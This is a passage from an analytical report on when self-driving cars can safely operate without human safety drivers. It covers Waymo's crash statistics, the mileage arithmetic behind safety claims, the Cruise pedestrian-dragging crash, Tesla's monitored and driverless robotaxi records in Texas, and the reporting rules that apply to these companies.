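This was a good reason not to sell a supervised car to commuters, but it didn't show that Google's software could drive alone. Google kept trained drivers in its test cars for years afterwards. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, dates Waymo's first driverless service for the public to 2020.

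Some claims about the harm that safety drivers do are exaggerated. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* reported in 2018 that human intervention had caused all the crashes in Google's early tests, but gave no source. Google's cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. In most of the crashes that developers reported to California from 2014 to early 2017, another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind, usually when the self-driving car was stopped or nearly stopped. A takeover by the safety driver is an unlikely explanation for many of those crashes.

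Federal crash reports suggest that drivers still prevent some collisions. In the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 159 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 that were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The self-driving vehicle struck the other party in 17 of the 105 crashes with no driver aboard (16%) and in 4 of the 53 with a driver (8%). The numbers are small, and the supervised cars belonged to a different mix of companies. The percentages are also shares of crashes, not rates per mile, because companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate those. Still, the pattern is consistent with drivers catching some of the software's mistakes.

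Developers may tolerate defects while a safety driver is there to catch them. A simpler remedy than removing the driver is to treat every takeover that prevented a crash as a defect and fix it before the driver leaves. Removing the driver first would put more pressure on the engineers, but pedestrians would bear the risk until the engineers finished.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the most published evidence that a car can do without a driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues made an independent comparison covering Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, using the company's mileage but their own reading of the crash reports.

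| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
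| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | Reportable, with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

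The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, leaving out freeways. It adjusts for how much its cars drive in each part of a city, because some districts have far more crashes than others. It also adds an estimate of the injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, about a third of all injury crashes.

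In San Francisco, these steps produce a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated only 1.27, using a wider area that includes Oakland and without adjusting for unreported crashes. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since its cars drive mostly in the dense city, but the fivefold difference shows how much the result depends on them. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half the lower benchmark, so its cars still have fewer injury crashes per mile, but the reduction is much smaller than the 90% Waymo reports for that city.

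Injury rates are also hard to compare because driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in their comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, found an injury in 28% of the more serious crashes involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When a passenger was aboard the driverless car, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. As a rough adjustment, raising Waymo's overall injury rate in the same proportion would take it from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark.

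Critics also object to comparing a new car full of sensors with the average human driver, who may be drunk, distracted or driving an old car. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some argue that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study published by Waymo in 2024 partly addresses this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over the study's 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

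The human benchmark isn't matched for time of day. Crashes are more frequent late at night, and Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the hourly mileage data to adjust for this. If its taxis drive more at night than other cars do, adjusting would make its record look better.

It is less clear how many of Waymo's remaining crashes a safety driver could have prevented. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they studied. Both reviews relied on descriptions written by Waymo, which may favour the company. Jang found that a language model reading such descriptions identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which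 the contact data showed that the self-driving car did the striking.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where they were driven. If the system only has to match an average driver, a safety driver would be redundant on those streets. The result doesn't extend to freeways, snow, or another company's software.

### How many miles would prove it?

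The evidence on deaths is thinner because deaths are rare. Suppose a car's true rate is r deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some value, a developer needs to drive far enough that a car with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a developer would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car does no worse. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gives this calculation. A fleet of 100 test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

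A death raises the mileage needed to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, though it doesn't prove that the car is worse. With one death in n miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate is about 4.7/n, so the developer would need roughly 435 million miles.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million target, but that target assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been in some. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A safety driver in the Waymo would have made little difference.

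The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. Figures from Teoh and colleagues imply that human drivers in Waymo's cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes over that distance, but this is very weak evidence that the cars were better than human drivers at avoiding them.

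Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure them sooner. Waymo had an estimated three serious crashes where 58 were expected, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This difference makes fewer deaths likely too, but software that causes few ordinary injuries could still have a rare fault that kills, and only more driving can show how often that happens.

Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that there was no proven, practical way to establish a self-driving car's safety before widespread use. She recommended letting companies operate more of the cars as they met stricter safety criteria, so that a serious defect would appear while few people were exposed to it.

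Waymo's expansion roughly followed this pattern. Its cars drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In spring 2026, the whole fleet covered about 50 million miles in three months. In the early years, the public accepted some risk without the evidence that now supports the decision to remove the driver. Another developer could take the same risk and have a worse result.

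### Why miles with a driver aboard don't settle it

A developer could try to collect the evidence with safety drivers aboard, when a failure is less likely to hurt anyone, but the crash record then reflects the software and the driver together. If f is the software's failure rate and m is the fraction of failures the driver misses, the rate of missed failures is f × m. When a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 3/n limit applies to that combined rate, so the limit on f is 3/(n × m).

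A clean record is weaker evidence that the software is safe when the safety drivers catch more of its failures. If the fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and its drivers catch nine in ten of the failures that would have killed someone, the software alone could still cause almost 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. If the drivers catch 99 in 100, the software's death rate could be a hundred times the human rate.

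Engineers have to simulate what would have happened each time if the safety driver had not taken over, as Waymo did for its 2019 test miles. A mistake in the simulation matters little for minor bumps, but deaths are so rare that changing the simulated outcome of a single takeover could reverse the conclusion.

Kalra described another approach, shadow mode, in which a person drives normally while the software makes decisions that the car does not carry out. Engineers compare the software's decisions with the driver's and investigate the differences. Because the person is driving, automation complacency is not a problem, and a company with many customers can gather a lot of data in weeks. But when the software would have steered differently, nobody knows how other traffic would have responded. Kalra considered the method promising but unproven.

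A developer that has driven 100 million miles on one software version can't simply count them towards the next, which may contain a new fault. The old miles are still useful evidence, because most of the software is usually the same and engineers can replay old situations with the new version. How much they count depends on what changed, and deciding that takes engineering judgement as well as statistics.

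A system can be mature enough to drive alone in one car and city and still need a human in another. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its software in a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist aboard, even though its other cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles without one. It planned to begin driverless trips in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver with employees as the first passengers.

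### What a safety case adds

Mileage shows only how a car has performed, so a safety case has to explain why anyone should expect the same next year. Kalra pointed out that older car-safety standards, such as ISO 26262, assume that a human driver can correct errors, so they don't fit a car without one.

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to identify what could go wrong, explain how the vehicle deals with each hazard, and support each claim with evidence. Someone independent has to assess the argument. After release, the developer has to keep measuring whether its assumptions still hold.

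Millions of uneventful miles provide almost no evidence that a car will never drive on after hitting a person, because the situation hardly ever arises. A developer could instead examine whether the sensors can detect someone lying beside or beneath the car, run tests with dummies, and check what the software does when it cannot identify what the car hit. These checks can reveal a sensor's blind spot before anyone gets hurt.

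The standard also requires a developer to consider everything the safety driver used to do. Besides taking control of the car, drivers notice smoke or a flat tyre, follow a police officer's hand signals, and get out to help after a crash. The car, a remote employee or somebody else has to take on each of these jobs.

UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a number of miles or define how safe is safe enough. A developer can write a persuasive safety case that overlooks a hazard, and an assessor may miss it too. Developers need crash data to catch such mistakes. Before removing the driver, a developer should want both a sound argument about rare hazards and enough driving to show that the common ones are under control.

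### Aurora and Cruise

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began a commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. A few weeks later it put someone in the driver's seat again, an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans*. Aurora said that the truck didn't need the observer to operate safely and that the observer would not drive. It later announced plans to introduce trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in 2026.

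If Aurora was right, the observer was an unneeded backup. Outsiders could do little to check this, because no national rule requires companies to publish mileage and Aurora did not answer the newspaper's questions about its human roles. PACCAR's request is a reminder that the hardware matters too. A truck with excellent software but an unproven steering component may still need a person who can respond if the component fails. That person would have to be ready to drive, because an observer who will not drive adds very little protection, even in the driver's seat.

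Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. The software had failed to recognise that she was underneath.

A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, because the pedestrian landed in front of the car with very little warning. But the driver would probably have seen her fall, felt the impact and kept a foot on the brake, which would have prevented the dragging. That would have depended more on understanding what had just happened than on fast reflexes. A safety monitor with a stop button might also have prevented the dragging.

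Neither a safety driver nor a remote assistant would necessarily have stopped the car. It moved off again within seconds, and a shocked safety driver who was used to it pulling over after a collision might have let it continue. A remote assistant would have had even less time to understand the situation. The following month, Cruise recalled its cars to change how the software responded after a crash, which protects people whether or not a safety driver is aboard.

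California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later admitted that it had not fully reported the dragging to federal regulators. The crash exposed a hazard that Cruise had not dealt with when it took the driver out. But a single crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers overall, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no mileage data.

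### Who decides

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for driverless testing, and a third for deployment, which allows public use. The first permits date from 2014, and the department began accepting applications for driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

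The DMV's 2025 proposal required 50,000 test miles at each stage before an ordinary car could move to the next, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. This minimum stops a company from skipping a stage, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the rate is probably below one crash in about 17,000 miles. The department therefore has to rely mostly on the developer's safety case.

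The federal government decides much less. Krisher (2024) reported in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* that no federal regulations dealt specifically with self-driving vehicles and that the country relied on companies to certify themselves. The cars must meet the safety standards for all passenger vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and seek recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes, though in June 2025 it raised the threshold to leave out many trivial contacts. As of mid-2026, companies still didn't have to report their mileage, which regulators need to calculate whether a company's cars crash more often after it removes the drivers.

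Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's self-driving test centre, told Krisher that the government should require a driving test. A car would have to turn left across traffic without a green arrow, halt at stop signs and yield to a small pedestrian. Such a test would keep some bad systems off the road and place little burden on good ones. But as Kalra had already noted, it couldn't establish that a car is ready to drive alone, because passing a few exercises is weak evidence of how the car would handle rare situations.

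The United Kingdom chose national approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving, and the company behind it takes responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for driverless passenger pilots before then.

The Act calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in most American comparisons, because careful and competent drivers don't drive drunk or look at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. Waymo has compared its software with a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard. British regulators may have to accept evidence of that kind, even though it is uncertain how a real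 person would have reacted.

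## What has happened where paying passengers ride in cars with a safety monitor?

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car, and started removing the monitors seven months later. Most of the crashes reported since then happened at very low speed, and few hurt anyone. But the monitored rides couldn't show that the cars were ready to run without monitors, and Tesla has published too little about those rides for outsiders to judge.

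### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

Tesla's Austin robotaxi service opened with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). On city rides, the monitor usually sat in the passenger seat with only a stop button, while Bay Area cars had an employee behind the wheel because California's rules still require a human driver.

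Where the employee sat also affected which crashes Tesla had to report. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that moving the employee to the passenger seat changed the Austin cars' classification from Level 2 to automated driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies to report some minor crashes for automated driving systems that they don't have to report for Level 2 cars. If Tesla treats the Bay Area cars as Level 2, their minor crashes may never appear in the federal data.

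In July 2025, a rider posted that his 42-minute trip was almost perfect, except that the safety monitor had to intervene at a railway crossing (Fortune, 2025). Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) described a federal inquiry into traffic violations within days of the launch.

Tesla tested cars without monitors in December 2025 and began removing monitors from the passenger service on 22 January 2026. Few cars ran without them at first. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported in March that, of 37 Tesla robotaxis in Austin, an independent tracker had seen at most eight without monitors, and only four in the previous 30 days. It added that a monitor might still follow in a separate car. A monitor in a following car can watch and report but can't press a button on the robotaxi's dashboard.

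Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston in April, again with a handful of cars. Texas's public register of automated vehicles listed 42 Teslas in late May and 1,302 by 10 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By the end of November it included 1,107 Cybercabs. The Cybercab is a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can drive it.

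These figures overstate the number of cars carrying passengers. Hale (2026) noted in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the registered cars on the road. The register also doesn't list the city, the number of rides or whether a safety employee is aboard, according to *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) from the French site Tesla Mag.

### The monitored crashes

For most of the first year, outsiders could count Tesla's crashes but not find out what had happened in them, because Tesla marked every description as confidential business information. It was the only company in the federal data to do this for all its reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

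By May 2026 Tesla had released descriptions of 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor aboard. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts them by who or what made contact.

| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 | An SUV from behind, a turning bus, a bicycle taxi |
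| The Tesla hit something with the software driving | 7 | A pole, a kerb, a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a dog |
| The Tesla hit something with a teleoperator driving | 2 | A metal fence, a construction barricade |

In six of the eight crashes in the first row, the Tesla was stopped. The worst injury in the 17 reports came when an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was moving forward at 2 mph. The monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation.

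A monitor can do almost nothing about a truck that rolls into the back of a stopped car, so the seven crashes in the second row are more informative. Some involved bad luck, such as the dog that ran into the road, but in others the software steered or reversed into a fixed object and the monitor did not stop it in time. These are the missed failures that f × m represents in the earlier arithmetic.

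To work out how often the software fails, we also need to know how many crashes the monitors prevented, which Tesla has not published. If the monitors caught one dangerous failure for each one they missed, the software alone would have had 14 such crashes instead of seven. If they caught nine for each one they missed, it would have had 70. The same crash record fits both cases, so it can't show that the car is safe without a monitor.

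Electrek called an earlier version of the record "particularly damning" because a monitor was aboard for every mile to prevent crashes. That criticism is reasonable for the crashes into poles and chains, but weaker for the crashes that other drivers caused, which made up nearly half the total.

### Are they worse than human drivers?

Many news reports compared these crashes with those of ordinary drivers. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counted nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles from July to November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reported 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles by February. The claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash nine times as often as people comes from comparing such figures with the human benchmark of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

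The two rates count different things. Tesla reported to the regulator that a bicycle taxi had clipped a car's mirror at a red light, which few people would report to the police. Jacobs also gives an estimate of one human crash every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes, which cuts the ratio from nine to under four.

Fortune (2026) reported that, by Tesla's own findings, its robotaxis were four times worse than a human. Tesla estimates that Americans have a minor collision about every 225,000 miles, which is about four times EVXL's figure of 57,000 miles for the robotaxis. But Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* explains that Tesla only counts an impact as a collision if it sets off an airbag or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Many of the 17 contacts in Austin were probably too gentle to qualify.

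A fair comparison that left out the eight crashes in which someone else hit the Tesla would also have to leave such crashes out of the human figure, because human drivers get hit by others too.

The mileage is also uncertain, because companies don't have to report it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency has not adjusted the crash counts for fleet size or distance. When NHTSA first released such data, it warned that they couldn't be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

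The record of monitored rides therefore doesn't establish whether Tesla's cars were nine times as dangerous as human drivers, four times as dangerous, or as safe. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that "we don’t yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, as Fortune (2026) reported. That was true of Tesla in early 2026, although Waymo had much stronger evidence by then.

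### When the backup was driving

In two of the 17 crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. In July 2025 a Tesla had stopped at the side of a street and failed to move off, so the monitor asked for help. A teleoperator took control, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The report lists a minor injury. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the teleoperator drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

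Tesla had told lawmakers that remote staff may drive its cars only below 10 mph. Remote driving was meant to let staff "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position" without waiting for someone to arrive, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). In both crashes, the teleoperator kept to the speed limit, which probably kept the damage small.

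These crashes count towards c, the rate of crashes that humans cause, not towards the failures that humans miss. The software had stopped, and the car was unlikely to hit a fence while stationary. The teleoperator then took over the driving, which left the monitor as the only safeguard. This is an awkward position for a monitor who has just asked the teleoperator for help and has good reason to expect them to solve the problem.

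We can't tell how much the monitors could have done in the two crashes, because it is unclear where they were sitting. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that they were behind the wheel in both, where they could have braked and steered. Most accounts of the Austin service place monitors in the passenger seat, and the federal descriptions say only that one was present.

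Three more such crashes followed in 2026. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that in May a teleoperator in Houston drove onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. In August other teleoperators hit a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, both at about 1 mph or less. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* notes that Tesla does not disclose how often remote staff take over, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the five crashes.

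Waymo has avoided this risk by not letting remote staff drive. It told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that these staff advise the software, which can reject their advice. The exception is a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, which Waymo said it had used only in training. The drawback is that a car nobody can drive remotely may block a street until someone reaches it.

### "Zero notable incidents"

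In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if this is true under any definition of "notable", by the 3/n rule we could be 95% confident only that such incidents happen less than about once every 127,000 miles (380,000 ÷ 3).

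A clean record over 380,000 miles is weak evidence that a car is safer than the average human driver. A driver who averages one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles would have a 47% chance of driving that far without one.

The claim also depends on the word "notable", which Compton doesn't define. It can't mean any crash that Tesla has to report, because federal data show about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, including the one involving a tree stump in Houston. It's reasonable to consider a 2 mph bump trivial, but a company should define "notable" before counting crashes.

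### The federal data from November

The federal data reported in November 2026 run through September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, or about 83,000 miles per reported crash.

The apparent improvement on the earlier rate of one crash in 57,000 miles with monitors doesn't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer. Outsiders estimated the earlier mileage, and Tesla changed its software and its streets in the meantime. With 14 crashes in one group and 24 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

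Tesla's robotaxi mileage rose faster than its driverless crashes, although Motorhead argues from the crashes that the robotaxis became less safe as their mileage grew. Crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's total mileage went from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September.

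| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles (approximate) | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 400,000 | 9 | 44,000 |
| August | 600,000 | 9 | 67,000 |
| September | 900,000 | 6 | 150,000 |

On these figures, the crash rate fell by about two-thirds. The monthly mileages are rough because Tesla's announcements don't fall at month-end, and late reports may add to the September count. Still, the figures don't support the claim that the driverless cars were getting worse.

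Most of the 43 crashes were minor. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph and none happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). These figures partly reflect where Tesla runs the service, so they are little evidence of how the cars would perform at highway speed.

AutoGuide also found four September crashes involving Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with steering wheels for human test drivers. One happened at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla filed all four as Level 2 and withheld the descriptions. They therefore aren't among the 43, although they involve the same type of vehicle and an employee whose job is to catch its mistakes.

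In October Tesla published its own safety report, covering 3.1 million driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla says that its cars injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. The company estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

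If Tesla's estimates for human drivers are fair, the injury result is very unlikely to be luck, since a fleet that averaged 9.1 injury crashes would have none about once in 9,000 tries. The result for pedestrians and cyclists could still easily be luck, because an average human driver would have a 59% chance of hitting none.

But Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. That exclusion is fair to human drivers only if the figure for human drivers leaves out the same kind of crash.

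One federal report is harder to reconcile with zero injuries. In September a Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, and one of them said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the federal data list the injury as minor, with hospitalisation. Tesla may not regard a pothole as a collision, or may doubt the rider's account. Or an employee may have been aboard, which would put the trip outside the report.

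### How Waymo and Baidu emptied their cars

Waymo began carrying members of the public around Phoenix in 2017 with a trained driver at the wheel, three years before it opened driverless rides to the public there. It published the contacts and simulated takeovers from the 6.1 million supervised miles its cars drove in 2019.

Tesla removed its first monitors after what the press estimated was less than a million miles of robotaxi service in Austin, and it has published no such simulations. It had far more experience from customers who supervise a related version of its software in their own cars. That experience helps engineers find faults, but it reflects the combined performance of the software and the people supervising it.

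The Chinese internet company Baidu moved its employees from seat to seat in Beijing much as Tesla did in Texas. It started charging for rides in 2021 with a safety driver at the wheel, moved the employee to the front passenger seat in 2022, and received permission in 2023 to run cars with no employee aboard. The city's authorities approved each step, which doesn't prove that the cars were safe but gave someone outside the company a chance to refuse. In Texas, Tesla decided for itself when to remove its first monitors, four months before the state's register became public.

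### Gradual removal or a public test?

There is a good case for removing monitors from a few cars at a time. Eight unsupervised cars on slow streets fit Kalra's recommendation of a small first stage, in which a hidden defect can hurt only a few people. Tesla also gave up less protection than a company that removes a full safety driver, because a passenger-seat monitor could only stop the car.

Staged expansion works only if the company waits for the evidence from one stage before starting the next. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have 9.1 injury crashes over 3.1 million miles, or about one every 340,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, its cars would need just over a million driverless miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than human drivers. They reached a million driverless miles around the start of September. By then Tesla had already expanded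 to other cities and was registering cars by the hundred, so it decided to expand before it had the later results, which were encouraging.

Critics see the service as a test on the public. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) complains that riders cannot independently tell which crashes the system caused and which were other people's fault. Tesla partly addressed this complaint by releasing the crash descriptions. But it still withholds how often monitors stepped in, which would reveal more about the software than the crashes do.

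The critics are clearly right that everyone near the cars was taking part in a test, because while the monitors were aboard, nobody had shown that the cars would be acceptably safe without them. Waymo's first passengers were taking part in a test too. A test on the public can be justified if the human and the car together are safe enough, but Tesla's monitors had weaker controls than Waymo's drivers, and outsiders had less evidence that they were good enough.

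Unlike passengers, pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from these cars, and a warning in the app does not protect them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA was looking in October into reports that Tesla's robotaxis had exceeded speed limits near schools. None of the reported incidents involved a collision or an injury, but children are the people most exposed to that kind of error.

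### What a passenger should be told

A passenger who sees an employee in the front seat will probably assume that this person can take over. In a Tesla with a passenger-seat monitor, the employee can stop the car but can't steer it. The company could explain this in one sentence before the ride. Passengers should also know that a remote employee may drive the car at low speed, since this has led to five crashes.

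People deciding whether to ride also need a crash record that gives separate mileage for cars with and without a monitor, lists every reportable crash in each group, and counts the crashes that monitors prevented. Tesla's October report covers only the driverless miles. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised miles. Passengers can't judge from a combined figure how safe the car is without a monitor.

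Tesla has argued that publishing its crash descriptions would harm it financially because competitors could use them to judge its progress. This may be true, but Waymo, Zoox and other competitors were already publishing theirs. Few passengers would read such reports, but they would benefit because journalists, insurers and researchers can use them to check a company's claims. For example, the 17 descriptions showed that Tesla was not to blame for many of its crashes.

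Leaving disclosure to each company also lets it decide what to count. IIHS told NHTSA in 2026 that the federal crash-reporting order is the only national requirement of its kind for automated vehicles. Senator Markey's office published a letter asking the agency for stronger data reporting, arguing that Tesla's safety claims shape how the public understands the risk. Companies already record mileage by whether an employee was aboard and where they sat, so adding it to the federal order would burden them very little.

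## Can ordinary users supervise an unfinished system?

Many owners of cars with supervised driver assistance probably watch it well most of the time. But a company that sells it to millions of people can't choose its supervisors or limit their hours, so it has much less control over how often they miss a mistake than an employer of safety drivers does. Developers of AI software agents now ask their customers for similar supervision, and the developers' data suggest that approving a machine's actions easily becomes a habit.

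### From employee to customer

| | Paid safety driver | Customer | Likely effect on the customer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Often weeks, on one system | Usually a manual and warnings | Higher, especially for failures the customer has never seen |
| Hours | The employer can limit a stint to an hour or two | No limit, even after a long day at work | Higher on long or late trips |
| Oversight | Sometimes a second person, a camera and a manager | An automatic attention check | Higher if the check is easy to satisfy |
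| Incentives | Paid to watch, and can lose the job for not watching | Paid for a product that makes driving easier | Higher among people who bought it so that they could do something else |
| Known defects | Briefings, if the employer provides them | Personal experience and other owners' stories | Low for familiar faults, higher for new ones |
| Freedom to take over | Often has to wait and see what the software does | Can switch it off at any time | Lower |

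The last row is an advantage for owners, because they are not running a test that they could disrupt. Nordhoff and De Winter found that some owners briefly tried each new software release to learn its limits, while others stopped using the software for a time because of its bugs. Both are sensible responses when nobody has explained an update.

How many failures owners miss can depend more on the worst owners than on the typical one. Suppose 95 owners in 100 miss one critical failure in 50, and the other five miss nine in ten. If they all drive the same distance, the group misses 6.4% of failures, more than three times the careful owners' rate, and the five careless owners account for 70% of the misses. An employer can look for careless drivers and dismiss them, as Uber did with nine who broke its phone ban, but a carmaker has to rely mostly on software to find careless owners.

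Some customers would never pass an employer's screening for safety drivers. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced driver assistance to get home after drinking. They may believe this is safer than driving drunk without it, and they might be right, but a taxi would be safer than either.

### What Tesla asks of its owners

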